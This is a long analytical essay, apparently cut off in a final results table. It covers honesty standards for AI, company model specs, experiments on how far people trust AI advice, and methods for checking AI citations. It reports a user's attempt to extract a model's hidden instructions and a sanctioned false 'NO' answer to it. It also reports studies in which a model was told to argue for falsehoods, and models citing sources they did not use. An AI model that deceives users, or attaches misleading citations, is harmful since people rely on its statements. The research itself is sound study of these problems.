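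A system could also comply by adding caveats. On disputed questions, such as whether minimum wages cause unemployment, evaluators would treat an overconfident answer as negligent but accept a suitably tentative one. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Developers might respond by adding caveats to everything, much as companies hide behind long terms of service. Evans and colleagues expect users to find this so irritating that developers will avoid it.

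The standard does not require sources either, so a chatbot that gives the right time complies without a link. A user who has doubts is supposed to question the system further, which Evans and colleagues call truthfulness amplification. She might ask whether a day of her own research would change her mind much. If the system has misled her with carefully chosen truths, its only options are to admit it, refuse to answer, or state a plain falsehood that an evaluator could catch.

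This is clever, and for a long medical explanation it would help more than a link to forty pages. But the user still has to trust the machine, and the method works only if the machine already answers readily and fairly truthfully. The traveller, by contrast, can check a link to the timetable without trusting the chatbot.

### Why machines and not people

Evans and colleagues give two reasons for treating machines differently. One is that the things that discourage people from lying work badly on machines. They use the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's list of four forces that control behaviour: law, social norms, the market and physical architecture, such as a wall that blocks people's way.

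Laws against fraud and perjury often require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish in a chatbot. Social norms work through shame and reputation, and a chatbot may not respond to either. The company behind it may care, but it can call the falsehood an accident, and sometimes nobody knows which company is responsible. The market also limits human lying, since a person who wants others to lie for him has to pay them and hope that none of them talks. Someone with enough computing power can spread far more lies without accomplices.

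Evans and colleagues would hold developers responsible for building a system that didn't aim reliably at the truth, and the organisation deploying it responsible for instructing or otherwise causing it to mislead. This responsibility would in effect be a substitute for shame, which was one of Hume's reasons for trusting human witnesses. It also answers the worry that nobody is responsible for a machine's assertions.

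The other reason is that high standards should be less burdensome for machines than for people, who can't easily avoid negligent falsehoods. To meet the same standard, a person would have to give up white lies, give a warning before every joke and never say anything that experts think is probably false. AI might eventually do this consistently, and developers might build systems that can't lie even when their owners tell them to. Such systems would be another example of Lessig's architecture, with the constraint built into software instead of a physical wall.

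Machines may also be easier to check than people. An evaluator could test a system before release or record everything it says, and few people would accept such treatment. Many existing laws require proof that a statement harmed someone, which takes more work than judging whether it is true. But records of a chatbot's statements also contain information about its users. A complete record of what a medical chatbot said, for example, would reveal a good deal about their illnesses. Evans and colleagues suggest automated evaluation as a way to protect privacy, but recording machines is still riskier than they make it sound.

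Evans and colleagues also argue that a machine's freedom to lie matters less than a person's. People need some room for falsehood to protect their privacy and speak freely, whereas restrictions on AI would leave human speech alone. This argument is convincing for a chatbot that answers questions, but less so when someone uses AI to write what she wants to say, because a limit on the machine then limits her too. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that some versions of the standard would stop AI systems from confidently asserting or denying that God exists, and that people who sincerely hold such views may object.

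Some falsehoods also do good. Fiction is easy to allow because a system can say that it is telling a story. It can keep a secret by always refusing to discuss the subject, so that a refusal reveals nothing. White lies and undercover police work are harder because they fail if the listener knows about the deception. For these, Evans and colleagues would allow a few closely supervised exceptions, perhaps with a court order for police work. They add that a system should be truthful about when it might say false things.

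Evans and colleagues also admit that a successful standard could encourage over-trust. People who know that AI is usually truthful will rely on it for bigger decisions, and the falsehoods that get through may do more damage. They reply that total harm would probably still fall and that high-stakes uses need extra checks anyway. This reply seems right for a hospital, which can insist on checks, but it doesn't help a user who has lost the habit of checking.

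### Certifiers and adjudicators

Two kinds of institution would apply the standard. A certification body would test a system before release and approve it if it was truthful enough. An adjudication body would judge particular statements that someone challenged after release. Either could be a government agency, an industry group, a department of a large platform or something decentralised like Wikipedia.

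If a chatbot states a negligent falsehood in response to one input in 1,000, a certifier needs thousands of test inputs to measure the rate, and those inputs must resemble what real users will type. People would take too long to mark all the answers, so machines would have to mark at least some of them. A developer might also cheat, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests, by building a system that lies only under some special condition. Users also need to know that the chatbot they are using is the one that passed. Evans and colleagues know of no general technical way to prove this remotely, so they rely instead on occasional audits and the threat of losing the certificate.

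Adjudicators avoid the sampling problem because they work with real conversations. They need a record of what the system said and in what context, and a way to handle large numbers of complaints. Evans and colleagues suggest starting with cheap software and reserving expert panels or juries for the few cases that remain unclear. In the station example, a certifier would have tested the chatbot on a few thousand questions about trains before the railway installed it, and an adjudicator would hear the complaint from the traveller who missed the 23:25.

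The 2021 proposal assumed that a group of human experts, given enough time, would outperform AI on almost any question. This was reasonable at the time but is now out of date. The proposal did anticipate the problem that arises when evaluators understand a subject less well than the system they are judging. They must either penalise claims they can't verify, which loses the benefit of the system's knowledge, or accept those claims, which lets the system lie freely. The proposal suggested using trusted AI systems to help judge the others, but this leaves open how to establish that those systems can be trusted.

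The standards could be voluntary, with certificates for companies that want to advertise their truthfulness, or compulsory within an app store, an industry or a country. They would also give dishonest operators a reason to pass their chatbots off as people. Evans and colleagues hope for laws against this, and note that a chatbot posing as a person couldn't claim a certificate.

### Capture, censorship and fixed ideas of truth

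An official body that decides what machines may call true is an obvious target for anyone with power. Evans and colleagues bring up the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They imagine a government appointing sympathetic judges to the adjudication body, and later judges following their rulings as precedent. AI systems that passed the early tests might help to judge the next generation, so one biased ruling could last for decades. Even without bad faith, a mistaken consensus could become entrenched because machines kept repeating it and were penalised for disputing it.

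The controls might also extend to human speech. Evans and colleagues describe a future in which everyone is expected to have an AI assistant vouch for whatever they say.

The proposal's main safeguard is that a system should be free to express almost any view if it marks the view as disputed. Any ban on a properly qualified opinion would be a warning sign under the proposal, which also calls for rulings to rest on evidence and stay open to revision. Several separate bodies might be harder for one group to control than a single body, though more bodies also means a greater chance that at least one is captured. Decentralised bodies might resist capture better.

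The caveat protects unpopular opinions well but helps less against a captured evaluator, who still decides which statements need one. A government that couldn't stop chatbots from mentioning a minister's fraud could require them to add that the authorities consider the story false. Many readers would then discount the true statement.

Evans and colleagues also worry that badly designed rules, expensive to follow but easy to evade, would hurt honest companies most. They reply that some rules for AI falsehoods will emerge regardless, so it is better to think about them early. That is a good reason to study such standards but a weaker one for adopting them, and they accordingly recommend only small experiments in narrow fields.

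### What OpenAI and Anthropic now ask of their models

Evans and colleagues argued that market pressure was unlikely to be enough, because customers can't detect every falsehood and much of the benefit of truthful AI goes to people who don't pay for it. Two leading developers have since published their own honesty standards.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model must not, by default, mislead anyone, either by saying false things or by leaving out something important. This rules out white lies, which many people would accept from a friend. If a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, the model may comfort him, but it may not say it is sure she will.

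The rule against lying is a default, however, and explicit instructions can override it. A business that builds a bot called Fred on OpenAI's GPT-4 can tell it to deflect questions about the underlying model, and OpenAI approves of the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." In another example, confidential instructions forbid the model to use the word "delve". A user trying to extract them demands a yes or no answer on whether the model has seen the phrase "Never use the word". OpenAI approves the answer "NO", which it labels a lie. It reasons that refusals can also leak secrets, since a user could guess one word at a time until one produces a refusal.

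Evans and colleagues would count that "NO" as a falsehood and would prefer a system that refused every such question, even those based on wrong guesses. They might accept the answer as one of their supervised exceptions, and OpenAI does at least publish the circumstances in which its models may lie. But a business can get Fred's evasion just by asking, without anything like a court order.

OpenAI tells its models to make sure all their factual claims are correct. Taken literally, this is stricter than a ban on negligent falsehoods. But a model that lacks confidence may look the matter up, hedge or say that it can't answer confidently, so the two standards are similar in practice. From best to worst, OpenAI ranks the outcomes as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

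One of the proposal's examples also shows how much its standard differs from a duty to cite sources. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. An answer that gives a figure from the 2022 census, and names the census, breaks the rules because the figure is probably out of date. The approved answer also names its source, but it is better because the model searched the web and found a newer estimate.

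OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and it has kept revising the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on false premises would apply, for example, when a traveller asks which platform the 23:40 train leaves from and there is no 23:40 train.

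Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its model Claude in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the document during training to criticise and revise its own answers. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude to hold standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in many standard visions of human ethics. The passage gives the example of white lies, such as telling someone that you love their gift. Thezvi approves and thinks Anthropic has to "go all the way".

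Both companies therefore expect more of their models than most people expect of each other, at least on white lies. But a ban on white lies requires honesty without raising the amount of evidence a model needs before it makes a claim, so the clerk with the old timetable would meet it. OpenAI's separate rule on factual errors is closer to an evidential standard, and is roughly the standard a conscientious reference librarian would set for herself.

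The two companies' approaches also differ from the 2021 proposal in how anyone could check compliance. Evans and colleagues wanted a standard that outsiders could apply to a statement without looking inside the machine. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company wants its models to exercise good judgement and apply broad principles instead of following specific rules mechanically. This may well produce better answers in unforeseen situations, but it gives an outside adjudicator fewer specific rules to check those answers against.

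For now, the developers write these standards themselves. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people surveyed around the world largely agreed with the Model Spec, and that the company changed parts of it where they disagreed. This gives the public some say in the rules, but it doesn't give the traveller who missed the 23:25 anyone outside the company to rule on the answer she got.

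## Experiments on how far people trust machine answers

A common argument for holding machines to a stricter standard is that people over-trust them, meaning they rely on them more than their accuracy warrants. If over-trust is widespread, users can't protect themselves just by listening carefully, and somebody else has to protect them. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2024, with results that seem to conflict. In some experiments people follow a chatbot that has just been wrong four times in a row, while in others they trust a text less because it has an AI label.

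### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test, in four experiments with the same basic design. Participants answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. Most of the questions concerned physics, probability or logic. One asked whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth scaled down to the same size would be smoother. Participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about what guessing would produce.

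Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

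| Experiment | Adviser | Did participants learn the right answers? | Won over by an adviser previously always right | Previously half right | Previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The 123 psychology students in Experiment 1 learned the right answer after every conversation with an adviser. The adviser's record strongly affected whether students followed it, but one that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of them to switch answers on the last question, though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Students had little confidence in their own answer to that question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. When an adviser that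 had been right four times argued for a false answer, it succeeded 96% of the time.

Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who never learned the right answers, and the adviser's record no longer mattered. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get the answers or not, which rules out differences between the first two groups of students as the explanation. It also made the adviser's task harder. The last question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Students who had been getting the answers mostly resisted an adviser with a bad record. Among those who hadn't, the adviser with a bad record was slightly more persuasive than the one with a good record, though this difference could be due to chance.

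Some students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message stating which answer was correct. The message persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of students who had a conversation with the machine. Much of the machine's influence therefore came from its ability to argue.

These results don't show that people are simply gullible. Someone who does no better than chance on physics questions has good reason to defer to a chatbot, and GPT-4.5 could have answered the questions correctly if the researchers hadn't told it to mislead. Students who never saw the right answers also had little to learn from.

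In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when students disagreed with the adviser, it won them over 81% of the time if it was arguing for a true answer and 48% of the time if it was arguing for a false one. Although nobody had told them which answers were true, they resisted some of the false ones. But on the last question they trusted the adviser as much as if it had been right all along. Hume thought that trust should follow a witness's record, but these students seem to have needed someone to tell them what the record was.

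Their resistance also depended on already having a view. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood if the listener was 90% confident in her own answer, but only about one point more persuasive if she was 50% confident. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, so this resistance gives them little protection when they need it.

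### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and had some of them act as advisers. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 as the AI adviser, and everyone receiving advice learned the right answers as they went. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI adviser 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. In first conversations where the two sides initially disagreed, before the adviser had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%.

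In the last conversation, an AI adviser that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gap between the AI advisers seems to come from people penalizing mistakes rather than rewarding good advice, since the AI already persuaded 83% of people at the start. The researchers conclude that trust in these systems is "lost rather than gained".

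The human advisers had little opportunity to benefit from being right, because they were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of physics, and on 48% of questions the researchers had them argue against their own answer. Even when human advisers argued for the truth, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5% of the AI's. One adviser said that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. The experiment compares a well-informed machine with a stranger who has just been handed an answer, so its results are relevant to the passer-by at the station but not to the clerk.

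Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Of those who talked to the AI, 94% guessed correctly, perhaps because its messages were about four times as long. So its success didn't depend on people mistaking it for a human.

One result gives weak support for holding machines to a higher standard than people. Human advisers won people over more than 65% of the time with true answers and only 33% with false ones, while the figures for the AI were 78% and 63%. Fricker says hearers should monitor speakers for signs of trouble, and perhaps this works on people but not on machines. But the difference between the two gaps could be chance, and much of the human gap came from advisers defending answers they didn't believe. When advisers argued for their own original answer, they succeeded 56% of the time if it was true and 43% if it was false. People who are sincerely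 mistaken, like a passer-by who misremembers the timetable, also give the hearer little to notice.

### Answers with no citations, relevant ones or random ones

A duty to cite sources is supposed to help by giving people something to check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust. In March 2024 they had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions on any topic and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions.

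Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five could be chance.

Ding and colleagues report that the increase held even when the citations were random, but their regression supports this less clearly than they suggest. It estimates that having a citation adds 0.39 points and that the citation being random subtracts 0.27, which leaves random citations only about 0.13 above none. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so this difference is hard to tell from zero. The analysis also treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the estimates look more certain than they are.

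The researchers found even the "valid" citations after ChatGPT had written its answer, by searching the web for relevant pages and attaching the top results. A reader could have used these pages to check the answer, but they didn't show where it had come from.

Participants rarely checked the citations, which appeared as numbers. Hovering the mouse over a number revealed the web address. Ding and colleagues counted hovering as a check, although it takes less effort than opening the page. By this measure, participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%, and 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once.

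People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The researchers had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. On that view, doubt makes people check. But checking may also make people doubt, and the experiment didn't separate the two because participants chose what to check. Answers with random citations that people had checked scored 7.55, which was not statistically different from the score for answers without citations. Yet after checking a random citation, people trusted the chatbot's later answers no less than before, much as the students who resisted individual falsehoods didn't hold them against the source.

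*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence that people overlook bad links, from a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. The experiment used text from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, on nine topics such as inflation and vaccines. Adding references raised trust in the text and willingness to share it. Broken, invalid or invented references raised them as much as valid ones did. The gain was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics, which did not include vaccines.

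### Why an AI label can lower trust

Li and Aral also presented identical text to people as either an AI summary or a traditional search result. People trusted it less when they believed AI had produced it, though this was the one result whose significance changed in one of the robustness checks. This finding fits poorly with the assumption that everyone over-trusts machines.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in a single experiment. They gave 142 people answers to health questions, written by either professionals or GPT-4, and labelled each answer as human or AI regardless of who wrote it. Readers rated GPT-4's answers slightly higher than the professionals', at 3.97 out of 5 against 3.89, but they also rated answers labelled as human higher than those labelled as AI, at 4.04 against 3.82. GPT-4's answers labelled as human scored highest, at 4.07, and professionals' answers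 labelled as AI scored lowest, at 3.76. Two researchers had screened GPT-4's answers beforehand, so trusting them was reasonable.

People can also prefer experts partly because of how experts write. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, showed 285 American adults advice on problems such as debt and investing. The advice for each problem was written in three styles, with the same facts, figures and recommendation. The AI version was neutral and analytical, the expert version was structured around principles, and the third version resembled an online forum post.

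Participants preferred the expert style to the AI style on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. They still preferred it on eight when the advice had no labels. Correct labels added little to this preference, but a false label led participants to rate the AI-style advice as better overall and better suited to the person in the story. Because the researchers constructed all three styles, the experiment doesn't show that people prefer real financial planners to real chatbots. A company could presumably instruct its chatbot to write more like a planner.

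Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 people rate how logical various news comments were on a five-point scale. Some comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people should go on fearing snakes because they always have. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label, while sound comments scored about the same under every label. The human label made readers more lenient towards fallacies, and they also spent less time on comments that carried it. The AI label didn't make them noticeably harsher. If this holds more widely, a chatbot presented as a person does more damage than one with no label, which matters for laws that require labels on AI content.

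The experiments measured different things, which makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. Sun and Kapadia and their colleagues asked for ratings, while Jones and colleagues counted how many people changed their answers. A reader can rate a text a fifth of a point lower because it is labelled as AI and still do what it recommends, much as the students followed an adviser they had rated as unreliable. The experiments also compared AI with different kinds of people, and someone may prefer a doctor to a chatbot but a chatbot to a stranger who thinks Everest is less than a mile high. In addition, a label is only a few words long, whereas a chatbot can present arguments throughout a conversation. People seem to discount AI as a category but still find a particular answer convincing when they read it.

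The subject probably matters as well. A physics puzzle has one right answer and most people have little at stake in it, but they may want a human involved in decisions about their own health or savings. None of these experiments varied all of these factors at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

### How often people open the sources

Outside the laboratory, people rarely open the links in AI summaries. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it, including nearly 69,000 Google searches. In March 2025, 58% of these people made at least one search that produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one, according to Pew's researchers, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*.

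The same passage reports that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Li and Aral ran 11,372 searches of their own and found that Google produced AI results for 49% of questions but only 4% of navigational searches, which are attempts to reach a particular website. People who search for a website usually click on it, so searches without summaries would get more clicks even if the summaries had no effect.

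That problem doesn't affect the 1% figure, but the figure doesn't measure over-trust. Someone who wants to know how long a film lasts has no reason to open the source, and ordinary life would be impossible if people checked everything they were told.

People open more links in experiments than in everyday use. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that participants in one earlier question-answering study opened at least one source 22–28% of the time. This is probably near the upper limit for everyday users, because study participants know that somebody is interested in their answers. Page design doesn't encourage people to open sources either. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examines 1,517 references in nine chat systems and concludes that current designs often reduce them to "static decorations".

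### Whether a stricter duty would help

Over-trust is a reason for a stricter duty only if the duty changes what people rely on. A duty to be more accurate clearly does. Jones and colleagues found that listeners who were unsure of their own answers were about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of a truth. In Iizuka's model, a user who can't tell true from false ends up with beliefs exactly as accurate as the chatbot, so if the developer halves the chatbot's errors, the user's false beliefs also halve without any effort on their part.

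A duty to cite sources is less certain to work because it relies on users to check them. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers and people would believe 70 of them without links. With links, the answers look more credible, so people who don't check believe 75. If users open the link for 1% of those 75 and always spot the mistake, they still believe about 74, which is more than they would without links. They would have to catch about 7% of the 75 errors to get back down to 70. If they caught 25%, they would believe about 56. I made up the 70 and the 75, but whatever the true figures are, links help only if enough people use them to outweigh the extra trust.

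Links also make people more willing to believe correct answers. If an AI label causes people to discount good information, the extra trust may be a useful correction.

The best evidence for links comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which found that clickable sources increased people's reliance on correct answers and reduced it on wrong ones, as a sourcing duty is meant to do. However, the researchers had checked that the sources contained accurate information. *Show me the evidence* suggests that the benefit may have come more from the sources' credibility than from what participants read in them. That explanation seems incomplete, since a respectable-looking link should make a wrong answer more convincing, not less. At least some people who opened the links probably noticed that the page contradicted the chatbot.

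Chatbots that search the web now rarely invent citations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found a rate of 1–2%. But a rule that only requires links might achieve little, because a chatbot could satisfy it by citing real pages that don't support its claims.

Making sources easier to use may help more than adding links. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants looked for errors in AI-generated answers about a document. Those who saw only the relevant passages did about as well as those who had the full document, and they worked faster. Participants who got a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also quick, but they relied on the explanation too much and made more mistakes. At the station, this would mean showing the relevant row of the timetable beside the answer, rather than linking to the full timetable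 or having a second machine confirm that 23:40 is correct.

Warnings have had mixed results. According to the review of earlier work in *PaperTrail* (2026), simple disclaimers that stay on the screen can be effective. Marking uncertain words also reduces over-reliance, but it often slows people down and doesn't reliably help them tell good answers from bad. Li and Aral found that colouring text by the AI's confidence lowered trust even when some of the colours indicated high confidence. Lower trust has drawbacks too, since a traveller who doubts a correct answer may pay for a taxi she doesn't need. Jones and colleagues told participants in their first experiment that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. This warning plainly wasn't enough, but we can't tell whether it helped, because every participant received it.

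Learning that the machine had been wrong did change people's behaviour in those experiments. The traveller will learn this if there is no train at 23:40, but someone who asks about her diet or about medieval history may never find out. A company could supply some of this feedback by telling users when it discovers that an earlier answer was wrong, which most people don't do after misdirecting a stranger.

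Citations may not protect even experts from wrong machine advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that doctors judging skin conditions became more accurate with a system that cites its sources, but also followed some of its wrong recommendations. The analysis of resistance to bad advice covered only 48 decisions, 23 of them with citations that seemed to support the recommendation, so it can't show whether the citations led doctors to follow wrong recommendations. The paper proposes an experiment in which doctors would get right and wrong recommendations with evidence that supports them, contradicts them, or is merely on the same topic, or with no evidence. That would come much closer to testing whether requiring machines to cite sources protects the people who use them.

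## Checking whether AI citations support the claims

A link protects a user only if the linked page supports what the chatbot told her. Checking one train time is easy, but checking a report with sixty links is tedious, so researchers have built mostly automated checks. AI citations do badly on these checks, but some of the failures come from the checks themselves, and human authors also often cite sources that don't support their claims.

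### The steps of a check

Suppose the station's chatbot writes "The last train leaves at 23:40 on weekdays and 22:55 on Sundays. Both trains stop at the airport", followed by one link. A checker first splits this answer into four claims, a departure time and an airport stop for each train. If only the Sunday time is wrong, half the sentences fail but only a quarter of the claims do.

Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked is hard. "Both trains stop at the airport" can't be checked until someone fills in which trains. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer in which the single word "tallest" carries a citation, where the claim to check is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Annotators in a pilot study for *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu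 Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) also struggled to agree on which scientific claims were worth checking.

The checker then pairs each claim with its citation. The link in the station example comes after the second sentence, so it might cover only the airport stops, or also the departure times. One rule applies a link to every unlinked sentence before it in the same passage. This fits the way people write, but it can lead the checker to judge a sentence by a source that wasn't cited to support it.

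The third step is to confirm that the source exists. For a web page, the checker tests whether the address returns a page. For scholarly references, Abu Ahmad and colleagues search CrossRef, a registry of publications, for the reference's identifier and, separately, its title. They accept the reference if either search finds a title at least 90% similar to the one cited. They ignore authors, year and journal because these often differ between databases even for real references, so a real title with the wrong authors passes.

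The next step is to retrieve the passage. The relevant line may be far down a long page or behind a paywall, and the page may have changed since the chatbot read it, as happens with timetables.

Finally, a person or a language model judges whether the passage supports the claim. A passage can support a false claim, as when last year's timetable lists "23:40" but the time has since changed. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements: that claims have citations, that the cited evidence supports them, and that the source is the right one to rely on when sources conflict. Only the third would catch the old timetable, and it is the hardest to automate because checking it requires knowing about the new one.

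### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that its citations support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the claims they accompany. For example, an answer might have 10 claims and 12 citations. Three claims have two supporting citations each, three have one supporting citation each, three have one citation each that doesn't support them, and one has no citation. Six of the 10 claims have support, so recall is 60%. Nine of the 12 citations support their claims, so precision is 75%.

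Recall measures how much of the answer a reader could confirm by following the links, and precision measures how often a link supports the claim it is attached to. A chatbot can raise one at the expense of the other. If it makes ten claims and cites a supporting source only for the safest one, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. If it attaches five links to every claim, recall will probably rise and precision will fall. A chatbot could therefore easily satisfy a sourcing duty that specified only one of these numbers without helping readers.

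Neither number depends on which claims matter. In another of Wallat and colleagues' examples, a user asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The chatbot answers three months, but attaches citations only to the word "novel" and to the title, which the user had typed herself. If those citations are accurate, precision is perfect even though "three months" has no citation.

The terms also vary between papers. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) defines recall as the share of a prepared list of correct sources that the system cites, so a system loses points if it cites an equally good source in place of one on the list. Recall figures from two papers may therefore measure different things.

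### Wrong answers and badly cited right answers

In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) distinguish wrong answers from incomplete citations, two problems that a single citation score can mix up. Suppose someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", no choice of citations can support it. If it answers "28 March 2004" but cites only the second document, the answer is right but the evidence is incomplete, because the reader still has to check that Kinshasa is the capital.

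To measure the second problem alone, Buchmann and Gurevych look only at questions that a model answered correctly. When one document was enough, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited it essentially every time. On questions that needed a chain of two to four documents, it cited 87% of the necessary evidence. All 18 models had trouble with these chains and tended to cite too few documents.

A traveller would much rather get the right time with a useless link than the wrong time with a tidy one. But a checker that tests only whether the link supports the claim may give both answers the same score.

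The Kinshasa example also shows a weakness in many checks, which judge each citation separately. Such a check could reject both documents because neither establishes the answer alone, even though the two together do.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

A system can add citations as it writes, or it can write the answer first and then search for sources. Saxena and colleagues compared eight methods of these two kinds, nearly all using the same small open model. Two library staff with experience in checking citations read 100 examples for each method and dataset. They found that the sources backed every claim in 78% of answers when the system added citations afterwards, compared with 69% when it cited while writing. Citations that were invented or came from outside the approved collection were also slightly less common when added afterwards, at 37% compared with 41%.

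In most of the automatic scores, adding citations afterwards covers more of the correct sources than citing while writing. On one dataset of questions, the most elaborate method of adding citations afterwards cited 75% of them, compared with 37% for its counterpart that cites while writing. On a fact-checking dataset, however, citing while writing reportedly scored 94% for correctness while covering only 27% of the sources. Saxena and colleagues define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a system that found 27% of the sources couldn't score above about 43%. They must have measured correctness, coverage or both differently from how they describe, and the human ratings are better evidence.

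Citing sources for more claims helps readers check them, but the sources had no part in producing the answer. A system that searches for sources after writing an answer is looking for agreement, and it can find a web page that supports almost any claim.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

Even a system that reads documents before answering may not use the ones it cites. For example, a language model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If it gets a document that says so, it may answer from its training and then cite the document because it matches. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

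Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with better controls on a small open model. They gave the model five passages and a question. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, for example, it answered that Heath Ledger does and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

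In this set-up the model always gives the same output for the same input, so any switch must come from the four added words. It switched for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct answers, did no better overall, so such training apparently doesn't teach a model to cite what it used. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more.

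It is less clear how much this should worry users. Someone who opens the passage about Ledger learns what she needs to know whether or not the model relied on it. Human authors also write down what they know and look for a reference later, and readers generally accept this if the reference supports the claim. Requiring machines to cite only what they used would hold them to a stricter standard than we apply to scholars.

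Wallat and colleagues' best argument is that in law or medicine, a reader may be unable to tell whether a complex document supports the answer, so she treats the citation as a sign that the system consulted the right material, which it may not have done. For a train time, reading the cited page is enough. If the chatbot gives 23:40 from its training data and cites a page that says 23:25, anyone who reads the page will notice the mismatch.

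### What "Cited but Not Verified" measured

The most informative audit for a sourcing duty is *Cited but Not Verified*, by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026). The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models as deep research agents, systems that run many web searches and write a report with links, on 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks. A conventional program, without AI, extracted each claim with its link, treating a link as covering the unlinked sentences before it. Another program downloaded the linked page, and each pair of claim and page then went through three tests.

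| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Passed the fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

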